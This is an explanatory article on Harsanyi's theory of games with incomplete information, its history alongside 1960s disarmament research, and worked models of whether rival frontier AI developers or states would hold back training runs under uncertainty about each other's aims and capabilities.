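# Harsanyi's Bayesian Games and Negotiations over Frontier AI: Modelling Uncertainty about Rivals' Restraint and Capabilities

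## Harsanyi's model of games with incomplete information and its link to arms control

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game has incomplete information when some players do not know the rules of the game, for example what a rival wants, can do or knows. Most real negotiations are like this. The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) developed the standard way to analyse such games in a three-part paper published in 1967 and 1968. The work earned him a share of the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, with John Nash and Reinhard Selten.

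Arms control advisers adopted the method in the 1960s. Researchers now also use it to model decisions about frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. A company or state considering whether to hold back a large training run (the long computation that produces a new model) usually has to decide without knowing whether its rivals would hold back too, how far along they are, or how dangerous they believe the technology to be. Any agreement among them has to hold under the same uncertainty. Researchers use these models to study how the uncertainty affects cooperation, and at what point verification (checking what the other side actually does) changes that effect.

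### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that covers whatever the player may observe. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, including how much risk it would run to get it. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) warns against reading payoffs as money or happiness, because the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them. Rationality in this sense requires that a player's ranking of outcomes be complete and free of contradiction, and that its choices follow the ranking, but it does not require decent goals.

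When a player is unsure what will follow from a choice, it multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Slantchev's example is a crisis between two states. State A believes that if it attacks, its opponent will fight with probability 1/3 and give way with probability 2/3. If A stands down, it expects the opponent to attack with probability 1/4, in which case A gives way, and otherwise to keep the status quo. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that A gets 10 if the opponent gives way, 6 for the status quo, 2 if A gives way, and 0 for war. Attacking is then worth about 6.7 and standing down is worth 5, so A attacks. If war is instead worth −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the value of attacking drops to about 3.3 and A stands down.

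Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them would gain by being the only one to change strategy. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right. So a game can have several equilibria, and none of them has to be good for the players.

To find an equilibrium, a player has to know the other players' payoffs as well as its own. In the crisis above, the opponent may not know whether A values war at 0 or at −10. It then cannot tell whether A is about to attack, so it cannot work out its own best reply.

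### The endless chain of expectations

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought that theorists had made so little progress with such games because of an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". Suppose two players each know their own payoffs but not the other's. Player 1's choice depends on what it believes about player 2's payoffs, which is its first-order expectation. But player 2's choice depends on what it believes about player 1's payoffs, so player 1 also needs a second-order expectation about that belief. It then needs a third-order expectation about what player 2 thinks player 1 believes about player 2's payoffs, and so on without end.

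The mathematics gets more complicated with each higher order of expectation. A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over payoffs, a second-order expectation is a probability distribution over such distributions, and so on. With five players, each has to form four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones. Harsanyi accepted that one could define these distributions properly, but found any model built on them too cumbersome to use.

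Harsanyi also argued that three kinds of ignorance all come down to ignorance about payoffs: not knowing what physical results actions will have, how much some player values those results, or which strategies a player has available. Suppose our side does not know how many firearms of a given quality the enemy has. We can describe this as not knowing how much destruction will follow if the enemy fires a given percentage of its weapons, or as not knowing whether the enemy can fire a thousand of them. In the second description, we can treat firing a thousand weapons as a choice the enemy always has, but give that choice a payoff so bad when the weapons do not exist that the enemy would never make it. The same method covers a player who does not know whether its rival has heard some piece of news, because a rival without the news lacks the strategies that depend on it.

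### Types and the opening lottery

Harsanyi first gathers everything a player privately knows into a single list of values, which he calls the player's attribute vector. The list covers the player's own payoffs and resources and its beliefs about the other players. Each possible version of the list is a type. His main example is price competition between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or finances. A firm's type consists of its costs, its financial resources, and how much it knows about its competitor. Two firms with identical costs are therefore of different types if one has better information.

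Harsanyi then imagines a lottery in which "nature" (the game theorists' name for chance) draws a type for every player before anyone moves. The draw follows one joint probability distribution over all combinations of types, which Harsanyi writes as R* and calls the basic probability distribution. Later writers call it the common prior. Every player knows R*, but each sees only its own type.

From R* and its own type, each player then derives its beliefs about the others by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. For two players with types c₁ and c₂, player 1's belief is

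R*(c₂ | c₁) = R*(c₁, c₂) / (the sum of R*(c₁, c) over every type c that player 2 might have).

Some made-up numbers show what this accomplishes. Let each firm have either low or high costs, with these joint probabilities:

| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 has low costs | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 has high costs | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A low-cost firm 1 concludes that its rival has low costs with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while a high-cost firm 1 puts that probability at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The two types start from the same table but reach different beliefs because a firm's own costs are evidence about its rival's (perhaps both buy from the same suppliers).

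The table also gives the firms' higher-order expectations, such as what a low-cost firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes. Firm 1 thinks there is a 0.8 probability that firm 2 has low costs, in which case firm 2 puts 0.8 on firm 1 having low costs. It thinks there is a 0.2 probability that firm 2 has high costs, in which case firm 2 puts only 0.2 on firm 1 having low costs. The third level of beliefs and every later level can be calculated from the same four numbers, so the regress is still there but nobody has to write it out.

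The result is a game of complete but imperfect information. Information is incomplete when players do not know the rules of the game, and imperfect when they know the rules but have not seen every earlier move. Game theory could already handle card games, in which players know the deck and how it is dealt but do not see each other's hands. Harsanyi represented ignorance of the rules as ignorance of an early move made by nature.

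The lottery is a fiction, and Harsanyi acknowledged that, taken literally, it implies that each player exists for a moment without knowing who it is. He offered a more natural reading, in which a social process selects the players from populations of possible players. R* is then the estimate of an outside observer who has all the information that the players share and none that is private to any of them. Selten suggested another version to him, in which every type counts as a separate player. The example above would then have four players instead of two, and each would choose a strategy before the lottery picks the pair that will meet. The versions are equivalent for most purposes, but Selten's is often the easiest to think with, because one can ask what the low-cost firm and the high-cost firm would each do, as if they were different firms.

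The construction requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, meaning that a single R* could have produced all of them. Harsanyi defended this requirement by attributing differences in belief to differences in information. Many theorists have disputed this position, now known as the Harsanyi doctrine.

Harsanyi's definition of a type looks circular, because a type is partly a belief about other players' types, which are themselves partly beliefs about types. For some years it was unclear whether types could capture all the endless chains of expectation that real players might have. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), started from the chains. They considered every infinite sequence of beliefs whose levels agree with one another, so that a player's second-order belief never contradicts its first-order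 belief, and so on upward. They proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, each such sequence corresponds to exactly one type in a single "universal" space of types, where a type amounts to a probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' types. Describing players by their types therefore leaves out nothing essential. The proof does not need a common prior, which is a further assumption about how the types' beliefs fit together.

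### Bayesian equilibrium

Once nature's lottery is part of the game, a strategy has to state what each possible type of a player would do. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of such plans, one action for each type of each player, in which every type does best given its beliefs and the others' plans. In symbols, with two players, V₁ for player 1's payoff and s₂(c₂) for what player 2's plan prescribes for type c₂, each type c₁ of player 1 must choose the action s that maximises

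the sum over c₂ of R*(c₂ | c₁) × V₁(s, s₂(c₂); c₁, c₂),

and the same must hold for every type of player 2. Harsanyi showed that this is the Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game. A player who picks the best overall plan before the lottery has also picked the best action for each of its types, except perhaps for types that occur with probability zero.

The same two firms now each decide whether to build a factory for a new product. A firm that stays out gets 0. A low-cost firm gets 6 if it builds alone and 2 if both build, so it builds whatever its rival does. A high-cost firm gets 1 if it builds alone but −6 if both build. It believes there is a 0.2 probability that its rival has low costs and will therefore build. Building is then worth at most 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the high-cost firm stays out. In the game's only equilibrium, a firm builds if and only if its costs are low.

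With probability 0.4, both firms have high costs and neither builds. If they had known this about each other, one of them could have built and earned 1. Neither has made a mistake or acted in bad faith. A one-in-five chance of meeting the dangerous type deters both, because the loss from meeting that type is much larger than the gain from meeting the other.

The two firms move at the same time. When players move in turn, the second can learn from the first's action. *John C. Harsanyi*, a memoir by the economist Kenneth Arrow (2001), describes the reasoning that follows. If player 1 would act differently depending on its payoffs, player 2 can infer those payoffs from its action. But player 1 can foresee this, and may hide its payoffs by acting the same way whatever they are. Whether this benefits player 1 depends on the game.

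The tool for such cases is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which other theorists developed after Harsanyi's papers. It requires each type's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onward, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. It also requires players to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each move they observe, wherever the rule applies. Suppose firm 1 moves first, and firm 2 has high costs and so begins with a probability of 0.2 that firm 1 has low costs. Firm 1's plan is to build for certain if its costs are low, and half the time if they are high. If firm 2 sees firm 1 build, it raises its estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is one third. If the plan were instead that no type of firm 1 ever built, and firm 2 saw it build anyway, the formula would divide zero by zero. The definition does not determine firm 2's belief in that case, so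 the analyst has to choose one, and the model's results sometimes depend on that choice.

### The link to arms control

Accounts of the method's origin often give it a Cold War purpose. Slantchev tells his students that game theory had stalled over incomplete information until the US government financed a series of studies that culminated in Harsanyi's papers. He says the impetus came from researchers the government had commissioned to analyse Soviet behaviour. He cites no source for this.

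Harsanyi's own 1967 paper fits the story only in part. He read the original version at a game theory conference in Princeton in April 1965, and the journal received it that June. He thanks the National Science Foundation, the Ford Foundation and a centre for behavioural research at Stanford. Government money therefore helped to pay for the work, but it came through the National Science Foundation, which funds basic science. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is not among the sponsors. Harsanyi returns throughout to the example of competing firms, and discusses the firearms in a single paragraph.

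The problem is older than any of these dates. In an interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond (2001), in *John C. Harsanyi*, Harsanyi traced his interest in game theory to John Nash's articles, which he read in the university library in Sydney. Economists could show that a buyer and a seller would settle between an upper and a lower price, but not at which price, and Nash's theory of bargaining implied an answer. By 1962 Harsanyi had published an article on bargaining when the opponent's utility function is unknown. It already dealt with the regress of expectations, and Arrow regards it as an early version of the later theory.

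Harsanyi advised the disarmament agency. The biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* dates this work to 1966–1968, when he and other prominent game theorists were consultants through Mathematica, a Princeton firm whose principals included Oskar Morgenstern, co-author of the founding book of game theory. By those dates, the first version of the paper predates the consultancy. The entry also describes the theory as influencing the project, for which Harsanyi's research "helped provide the theoretical basis".

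Still, the two overlapped more than this suggests. The project's research began in 1965, according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of the book that later collected its main studies. The project's original problem was gradual disarmament between two sides that did not know each other's arsenals or weapons technology, and so did not know what an agreement would be worth to them. This closely matches the definition of a game with incomplete information. Harsanyi revised his paper in June 1966 and June 1967, during his years as a consultant. He thanks several people for discussions, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who wrote the book of disarmament studies.

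The problem came out of bargaining theory, and a first version of the solution existed by April 1965. Harsanyi developed the published version among people who were working on disarmament at the same time, but the dates don't establish how much that work influenced it. These records therefore don't support the claim that the model was built for arms control.

Slantchev adds that applications of game theory "exploded" once the papers were out, though Harsanyi (1994) said in *Banquet speech* that practical uses stayed "very limited" until the mid-1970s. He blamed his colleagues' preoccupation with cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements. Many of the later applications were commercial. Arrow mentions sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do, firms that know their prospects better than their lenders, and wage negotiations under the threat of a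 strike. The disarmament project was thus both close to the method's origin and an early use of it.

### The vocabulary applied to frontier AI

Models of AI competition use this framework with little change, but a developer's type needs careful treatment because it has several parts that need not go together. A developer may sincerely want to hold back and also be far ahead, or be reckless and far behind, and its rivals may know one of these things without knowing the other. A developer's own type can also be evidence about its rivals' types. A laboratory that has just found a cheaper way to train a powerful model has reason to suspect that others have found it too, much as the low-cost firm suspected that its competitor had low costs.

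Second, a hidden type differs from a hidden action. Inspectors cannot directly observe whether a rival would like to break an agreement, which is part of its type, but they may be able to find out whether it is currently taking an action such as a secret training run. Verification of training limits addresses uncertainty about actions, although its findings may also change beliefs about the rival's type.

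| Harsanyi's term | In his two-firm example | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two competing firms | AI companies, or the states that host and regulate them |
| Actions | Prices and output | Hold (hold back a frontier training run) or train (carry it out) |
| Type: aims | What each firm gains from each outcome | Safety type: a conditional type prefers to hold if it is confident enough that its rival will hold; a racing type, without verification, prefers to train whatever its rival does |
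| Type: resources | Costs and finances | Capability: chips, staff, algorithms, and closeness to the next advance |
| Type: information | What a firm has found out about its competitor | What a developer has learned about its rivals' progress and intentions, and its own evidence of danger |
| Basic probability distribution (common prior) | The odds of each combination of types, known to both firms | The odds of each combination of aims, capabilities and information, known to all developers |
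| Bayesian equilibrium | A pricing plan for every type of firm | A plan to hold or train for every type of developer, each the best reply to the others |

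## Two developers deciding whether to hold back a training run: a worked game

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to hold back their next frontier training run. They decide at the same time, and neither can check what the other does. Each knows its own type but not its rival's. A conditional developer is willing to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will, while a racing developer will train regardless.

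The payoffs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| Outcome for a developer | Conditional type | Racing type |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4 | 4 |
| It trains, its rival holds | 3 | 5 |
| Both train | 1 | 1 |
| It holds, its rival trains | 0 | 0 |

The types differ only in the second row. Both would like a lead, but only a racing type thinks it is worth the danger of a run that nobody else is making. For both types, the worst outcome is to hold while the rival pulls ahead.

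### The trust threshold

Let q be the probability a developer puts on its rival holding. For a conditional type, holding is worth 4q, because it gets 4 if the rival holds and 0 if not. Training is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Holding is at least as good when 4q ≥ 1 + 2q, so a conditional type holds only if q is at least 1/2. For a racing type, training is worth 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. That is 1 more than the 4q it gets from holding, so it trains whatever it believes about its rival.

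The conditional type's trust threshold of 1/2 depends on two gaps between payoffs. Let a be what a developer gains by holding instead of training when its rival holds (here 4 − 3 = 1). Let b be what it loses by holding when its rival trains (here 1 − 0 = 1). When a and b are positive, the threshold is b/(a + b). The gap between joint restraint and a race does not appear in this formula. If joint restraint were worth 9 instead of 4, and training alone 8 instead of 3, both developers would have far more to gain from joint restraint, but each would still need to assign a probability of at least 1/2 to the other holding.

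"Everyone trains" is also always an equilibrium. If each developer expects the other to train whatever its type, then q is 0, holding is worth 0 and training is worth 1, so even a conditional type would train. This remains true even if both developers are certain to be conditional.

Two conditional types that know each other's type are in a stag hunt, a game with one equilibrium in which both hold back and another in which both train. Two racing types are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by training whatever the other does, although both would prefer the payoff of 4 from joint restraint to the 1 from a race. A conditional developer that does not know its rival's type therefore does not know whether joint restraint is possible.

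### Why the joint odds matter

Now let chance draw the two types with these probabilities, which both developers know:

| | Developer 2 is conditional | Developer 2 is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 is conditional | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Developer 1 is racing | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A developer is conditional with probability 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, which is below the threshold. But once a developer knows that it is conditional itself, it puts probability 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78, on its rival being conditional too. If it expects conditional rivals to hold, then holding is worth about 3.1 and training about 2.6, so it holds. Its rival can reason the same way, and the result is a Bayesian equilibrium in which conditional types hold and racing types train.

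Suppose each developer is still conditional with probability 0.45, but chance now draws the two types independently. A conditional developer then learns nothing about its rival from its own type. It assigns only a 0.45 probability to the rival being conditional, so holding is worth at most 1.8, while training would be worth 1.9. It therefore trains, and "everyone trains" is the only equilibrium. An outsider who knew only the share of developers that were conditional could not tell the two cases apart.

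With the correlated types, at least one developer still trains with probability 0.65 in the better equilibrium, and both hold with probability 0.35. There is a 0.20 probability that one developer is conditional and the other racing, in which case the conditional one holds and gets 0. Both types nevertheless average more than the 1 they would each get if everyone trained. The conditional type averages 3.1, and the racing type averages 1.7 because it sometimes meets a rival that holds.

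Whether real developers' types are correlated depends on what makes them cautious. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models types as independent, on the grounds that the costs and benefits of new weapons depend largely on psychological, moral, economic and political considerations peculiar to one country or leader, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear state. Some of this applies to AI companies, whose founders and investors differ. But developers also read the same research and run similar experiments, so a warning sign that has made one of them cautious may well have reached the others.

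The developers' types can also be negatively correlated, for example if safety-minded researchers leave one laboratory for its rival, making the first more reckless and the second more cautious. Suppose both developers are conditional with probability 0.25, each mixed case has probability 0.30, and both are racing with probability 0.15. Each developer is then conditional with probability 0.55, which is above the threshold. But a conditional type assigns a probability of only 0.25/0.55, about 0.45, to its rival being conditional, so it trains.

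### Adding capability

So far a type has consisted only of aims, but now it also includes capability. A developer with racing aims may be too far behind to gain much from a secret run, so that training against a rival that holds gives it 3.5 instead of 5. Holding is still worth 4q, while training is worth 3.5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2.5q. The developer therefore holds if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold is at least 2/3. Its aims have not changed, but strictly speaking it is no longer a racing type, because a racing type prefers to train whatever its rival does.

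| Aims | Capability | Payoff for training while the rival holds | Holds if q is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Any (for simplicity) | 3 | 1/2 |
| Racing | Close to the next advance | 5 | Never holds |
| Racing | Far behind | 3.5 | 2/3 |

Suppose chance draws each developer independently, with probability 0.45 of being conditional, 0.25 of having racing aims but being far behind, and 0.30 of being a capable racer. ("Far behind" means far from the next advance, so both developers can be far behind at once.) If only the first two kinds hold, the probability q that a rival holds is 0.70. That is high enough for both kinds to prefer holding, so their holding is an equilibrium. An observer who sees a developer hold should then assign a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, to its aims being conditional, and 0.36 to its holding only because it lacks the means to profit from training.

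The difference matters when capabilities change. If new chips or a stolen algorithm made the weak racers capable, and both sides knew it, those racers would train. The probability of meeting a rival that holds would then fall to at most 0.45, so the conditional developers would train too. Their own aims and capabilities would not have changed, but their restraint had depended on some of their possible rivals being weak.

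Holding is more informative when trust is moderate. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35 for the same three kinds, q cannot reach 2/3, so weak racers train. Conditional developers can still hold, because q is 0.55 when only they hold. In that equilibrium, an observer who sees a developer hold can infer its aims.

Being behind can also make a player more willing to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading state and a lagging one, each of which either pauses or races towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In their model, a state that pauses puts safety first but can still win later, and a state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one case, the winner takes all, technological uncertainty is low, and the leader is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance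 of winning if both pause. By racing alone, the laggard raises its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent. Their formulas imply that the leader pauses, even against a racing laggard, once a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6.

The two models give different results because they value joint restraint differently for the weaker side. In the worked game, a developer that is far behind still gets the full payoff of 4 if both hold. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause leaves the laggard with a 12 per cent chance of the only prize, so it has little to protect. How a laggard behaves depends partly on whether an agreement stops the contest or only slows a race that the leader will probably win.

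### Kydd's models of trust between states

The worked game closely resembles models that the political scientist Andrew Kydd developed for relations between states. His models address the security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe frighten one another by arming. Robert Jervis described this dilemma in 1978 as a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if everyone knows the game is a stag hunt, it is unclear why rational states could not refrain from arming. Jervis attributed the failure partly to irrationality.

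In Kydd's 1997 article *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, states do not know each other's preferences, and one side's military build-up can rationally increase the other's fear even if nobody is biased. Some states in the model are greedy and others only seek security. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, which is the same kind of result as the trust threshold.

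Kydd took this further in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with specific payoffs. A benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation, and its other payoffs are the same as the benign state's. These numbers differ from those in the worked game, but the gaps a and b are the same as in that game for each type. So here too, a benign state cooperates only if it puts a probability of at least 1/2 on the other cooperating, and a hostile state always defects.

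Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is benign. That is a belief about the other side's type, whereas q is a belief about its action, and the two are equal only if benign types cooperate. A developer could be quite sure that its rival was a conditional type and still expect the rival to train, because it thought the rival expected it to train too.

Yoder and Haynes, like Kydd, set aside the equilibrium in which everyone defects. They think it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough would settle on an outcome that is worse for both. Their reasoning is easier to accept for two states meeting for the first time than for an industry in which everyone is already training and long experience has led developers to expect their rivals to carry on.

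In Kydd's two-round reassurance model, benign states can use a first round with suitably small stakes to show that they are benign, however low their initial trust. When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, players cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder.

### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

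Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), not a prisoner's dilemma. They dispute the view that the United States must build ASI before China does. That view assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what ASI would mean and care most about their own survival.

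Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what follows. A nuclear-armed rival might attack a project that threatened to make its deterrent useless. If the builders lost control of a system that could defeat the world's armies, their own state would be among the victims. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state that believed its rival would not build ASI would not want to build it either.

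Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both cooperate, 1 for each if both defect, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their table shows a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is read first. Read in the usual order, it makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other side does.) With these payoffs, a is 8 and b is 1, so a state needs to assign a probability of only 1/9 to its rival cooperating for cooperation to be worthwhile.

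The argument puts all the probability on the cell of Harsanyi's type table in which both states are conditional. Both know this, so the only open question is which equilibrium they will reach. Katzke and Futerman can therefore say that it would be enough for the two sides to show each other that they are reliably rational.

A sceptic can deny that everyone belongs in that cell. Some leaders may want to dominate their rivals, and others may look as if they do. Katzke and Futerman quote the hope of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and say that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry. A government could also have a racing type's payoffs without any ill will, because it thinks the risk of losing control is small. Katzke and Futerman could answer that advocates of racing also describe the race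 as defensive. But the sceptic only needs to show that the chance of a hostile rival is large enough to matter, which depends on the threshold.

The figure of 1/9 is much less secure than the general argument. It assumes that being left behind (a payoff of 0) is almost as good as racing (1). If ASI gives a decisive military advantage, which is also what makes a race so dangerous, then holding back while a rival races could be far worse than joining a race that one might win. Replacing the 0 with −8 raises the threshold from 1/9 (about 0.11) to 9/17 (about 0.53).

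Katzke and Futerman give an example with a similar result. Suppose the US is about to build ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. A state concerned only with survival would then go ahead. Given the 10 per cent risk of losing control, it would stop only if it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to China not building ASI. Katzke and Futerman present this as a case where national and human interests diverge, before adding the other dangers of a race. If those dangers raised the total risk of going ahead to 50 per cent, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

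Two other models make the source of the threshold clearer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that can each develop AI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c from the added risk. Accelerating also gives a country a better chance of arriving first, worth g in expectation. When g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria, like the stag hunt. Both countries have the same information, so the model contains no private types, but its payoffs still imply a trust threshold of g/c. If c is only slightly larger than g, restraint is an equilibrium but requires near certainty that the rival will hold back. If c is ten times as large as g, a one-in-ten chance that the rival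 will hold back is enough.

A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar result with an explicit probability p that the winner loses control of its AI. Winning safely is worth W, losing to a rival's safe AI costs the same amount, and loss of control costs D. Building alone is worse than joint restraint when pD is larger than (1 − p)W. If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once p passes 10 per cent. The post uses this to argue that an agreement is possible in principle for people who hold the views that several laboratory chiefs have expressed. Its assumptions also imply a trust threshold, (1 − p)W/(pD), which falls quickly as the danger rises:

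| Chance that the winner loses control (p) | Trust needed to hold, if D = 9W |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 12% | 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.26 |

Someone who thinks p is 12 per cent and someone who thinks it is 30 per cent are both in a stag hunt, but the first needs to be about three times as confident that the rival will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman claim that, in general, a state needs less trust to hold back as the gap between joint restraint and a race widens. This holds in both models because a project does as much damage when only one side races as when both do. It would not hold if the danger came mainly from both sides racing at once, as in the earlier example where joint restraint was worth 9 and training alone 8. The claim fits their own argument, since each of their three dangers would threaten a state that built ASI alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies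 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and China sabotage each other, and concludes that adding existential and other systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Another objection applies even if nobody is a racing type. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two states that each receive slightly inaccurate information about whether military technology favours attack. If it does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma; otherwise, they are in a stag hunt. Both are observing the same fact, so their types can be very closely correlated. But under the model's assumptions, both defect in the only equilibrium, even when each is certain that the game is a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain of it, because doubt remains further along the chain of beliefs about beliefs. Correlation therefore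 does not make restraint possible here, as it did in the worked game. In two of the paper's three examples, this result requires a trust threshold above 1/2, so the worked game is on the boundary. For AI, the shared fact might be how decisive a secret lead would be. If two governments still had doubts of this kind, convincing each other of their good sense would not be enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the blog post, doubts that rivals could trust each other enough in practice. He argues that an agreement in a close race would be very unstable, because "breakout" is too easy and each side would fear that the other was about to attempt it. On this view, two conditional types could both want restraint and still never reach the threshold. Katzke and Futerman reply that an ASI project would need huge data centres, which a rival could easily observe. They concede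 that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

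## The disarmament research of the 1960s: what repeated moves reveal

The developers in the worked game chose only once, but rivals in an arms race choose many times and can learn from each other's earlier moves. The theory of this kind of learning grew out of work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, credits Herbert Scoville, a senior official there, with prompting the agency to pay prominent game theorists to study arms control bargaining. The contractor was Mathematica, which Morgenstern had founded with the mathematician Harold Kuhn a few years earlier.

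Robert Aumann of the Hebrew University described the project in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006). Mathematica started working for the agency in 1964. One project dealt with inspection, and a larger one with the disarmament talks between the US and the Soviet Union in Geneva. The team on the Geneva project included Kuhn, Aumann, Gerard Debreu, Herbert Scarf, Jim Mayberry, Michael Maschler, Reinhard Selten and Harsanyi. Richard Stearns joined later.

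In gradual disarmament, each side gives up weapons in stages, but its security depends on how many the other side keeps. Because the US and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals secret, neither government could tell what an agreement would be worth to it. The talks took place repeatedly, so Aumann and Maschler modelled them as a repeated game. An American proposal in one round might give the Soviets a clue about the US arsenal and so change what they did in later rounds.

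### One informed player

Aumann and Maschler's basic model, which Renault (2018) sets out in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, is simpler than the problem they started from. Chance picks a state, say a or b, with probabilities that both players know. Only player 1 sees the state, so the state is player 1's type. They then play the same game repeatedly. In each round they choose at the same time, then each sees what the other chose. The game is zero-sum, so whatever player 1 gains, player 2 loses. Both care about their average payoff over a very long run. Aumann and Maschler defended this last assumption partly by arguing that players often do not know how long their game will last.

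Player 1 could simply ignore what it knows and behave the same way in both states. Player 2 would then learn nothing, and the two would in effect be playing a game whose payoffs are the average of those in state a and state b. Let p be the probability that player 2 puts on state a. The value u(p) is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself per round in this average game:

u(p) = max over x of min over y of [p × Gᵃ(x, y) + (1 − p) × Gᵇ(x, y)],

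where x and y are the players' choices, which may be random, and Gᵃ and Gᵇ are player 1's payoffs in the two states. The question is when player 1 can do better than u(p) by using its information.

### A secret to keep and a secret to give away

Suppose a developer has a secret lead in either coding or chip design, and its rival thinks the two equally likely. Each quarter, the developer pushes one field and the rival guards one. The developer gains 1 if it pushes the field where it leads while the rival guards the other. (The story is invented, but the payoffs are those of one of the standard examples.)

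| | Lead in coding, rival guards chip design | Lead in coding, rival guards coding | Lead in chip design, rival guards chip design | Lead in chip design, rival guards coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pushes coding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer pushes chip design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the developer pushes the field where it leads, its expected payoff in the first quarter is 1/2, because the rival has an even chance of guarding the wrong field. But the rival learns from this move where the developer leads and guards that field from then on, so the developer's long-run average payoff is 0.

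The developer does better if it ignores where its lead is and pushes coding with the same probability x in either case. Its expected payoff is then px when the rival guards chip design and (1 − p)(1 − x) when the rival guards coding. Setting x = 1 − p makes both equal to p(1 − p), so u(p) = p(1 − p). At p = 1/2, the developer chooses a field by tossing a fair coin each quarter and averages 1/4. Keeping its lead secret this way means spending half its effort on the field where it has no lead.

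With the signs reversed, the developer has a hidden flaw in one of two products and loses 1 if it ships the flawed one in a quarter when the rival attacks that product. If the developer ignores what it knows, the same calculation gives u(p) = −p(1 − p), or −1/4 at p = 1/2. If it ships only the sound product, the rival soon learns where the flaw is but cannot use that knowledge, so the developer gets 0 every quarter, its best possible result.

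### The concavification theorem

Both answers follow from Aumann and Maschler's main theorem, which states that the long-run value of the repeated game is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. Theorists call this function the concavification of u, written cav u. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The curve p(1 − p) is already concave, so the value at 1/2 is 1/4 and the developer should conceal everything. The curve −p(1 − p) is 0 at both ends and negative in between. The smallest concave function above it is the flat line at 0, which the developer achieves by revealing everything.

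The straight lines come from averaging over player 2's possible beliefs. If player 1 lets its moves depend on the state, player 2's belief shifts from p to one of several new beliefs, whose average, weighted by how likely each is, must equal p. Conversely, player 1 can produce any set of beliefs that averages to p by choosing how often to make each move in each state. If player 1 then stops using its information, it gets the average of u at those beliefs, with the same weights. On a graph, this average lies on a straight line between points of the curve, so player 1 gains by revealing something wherever such a line runs above the curve.

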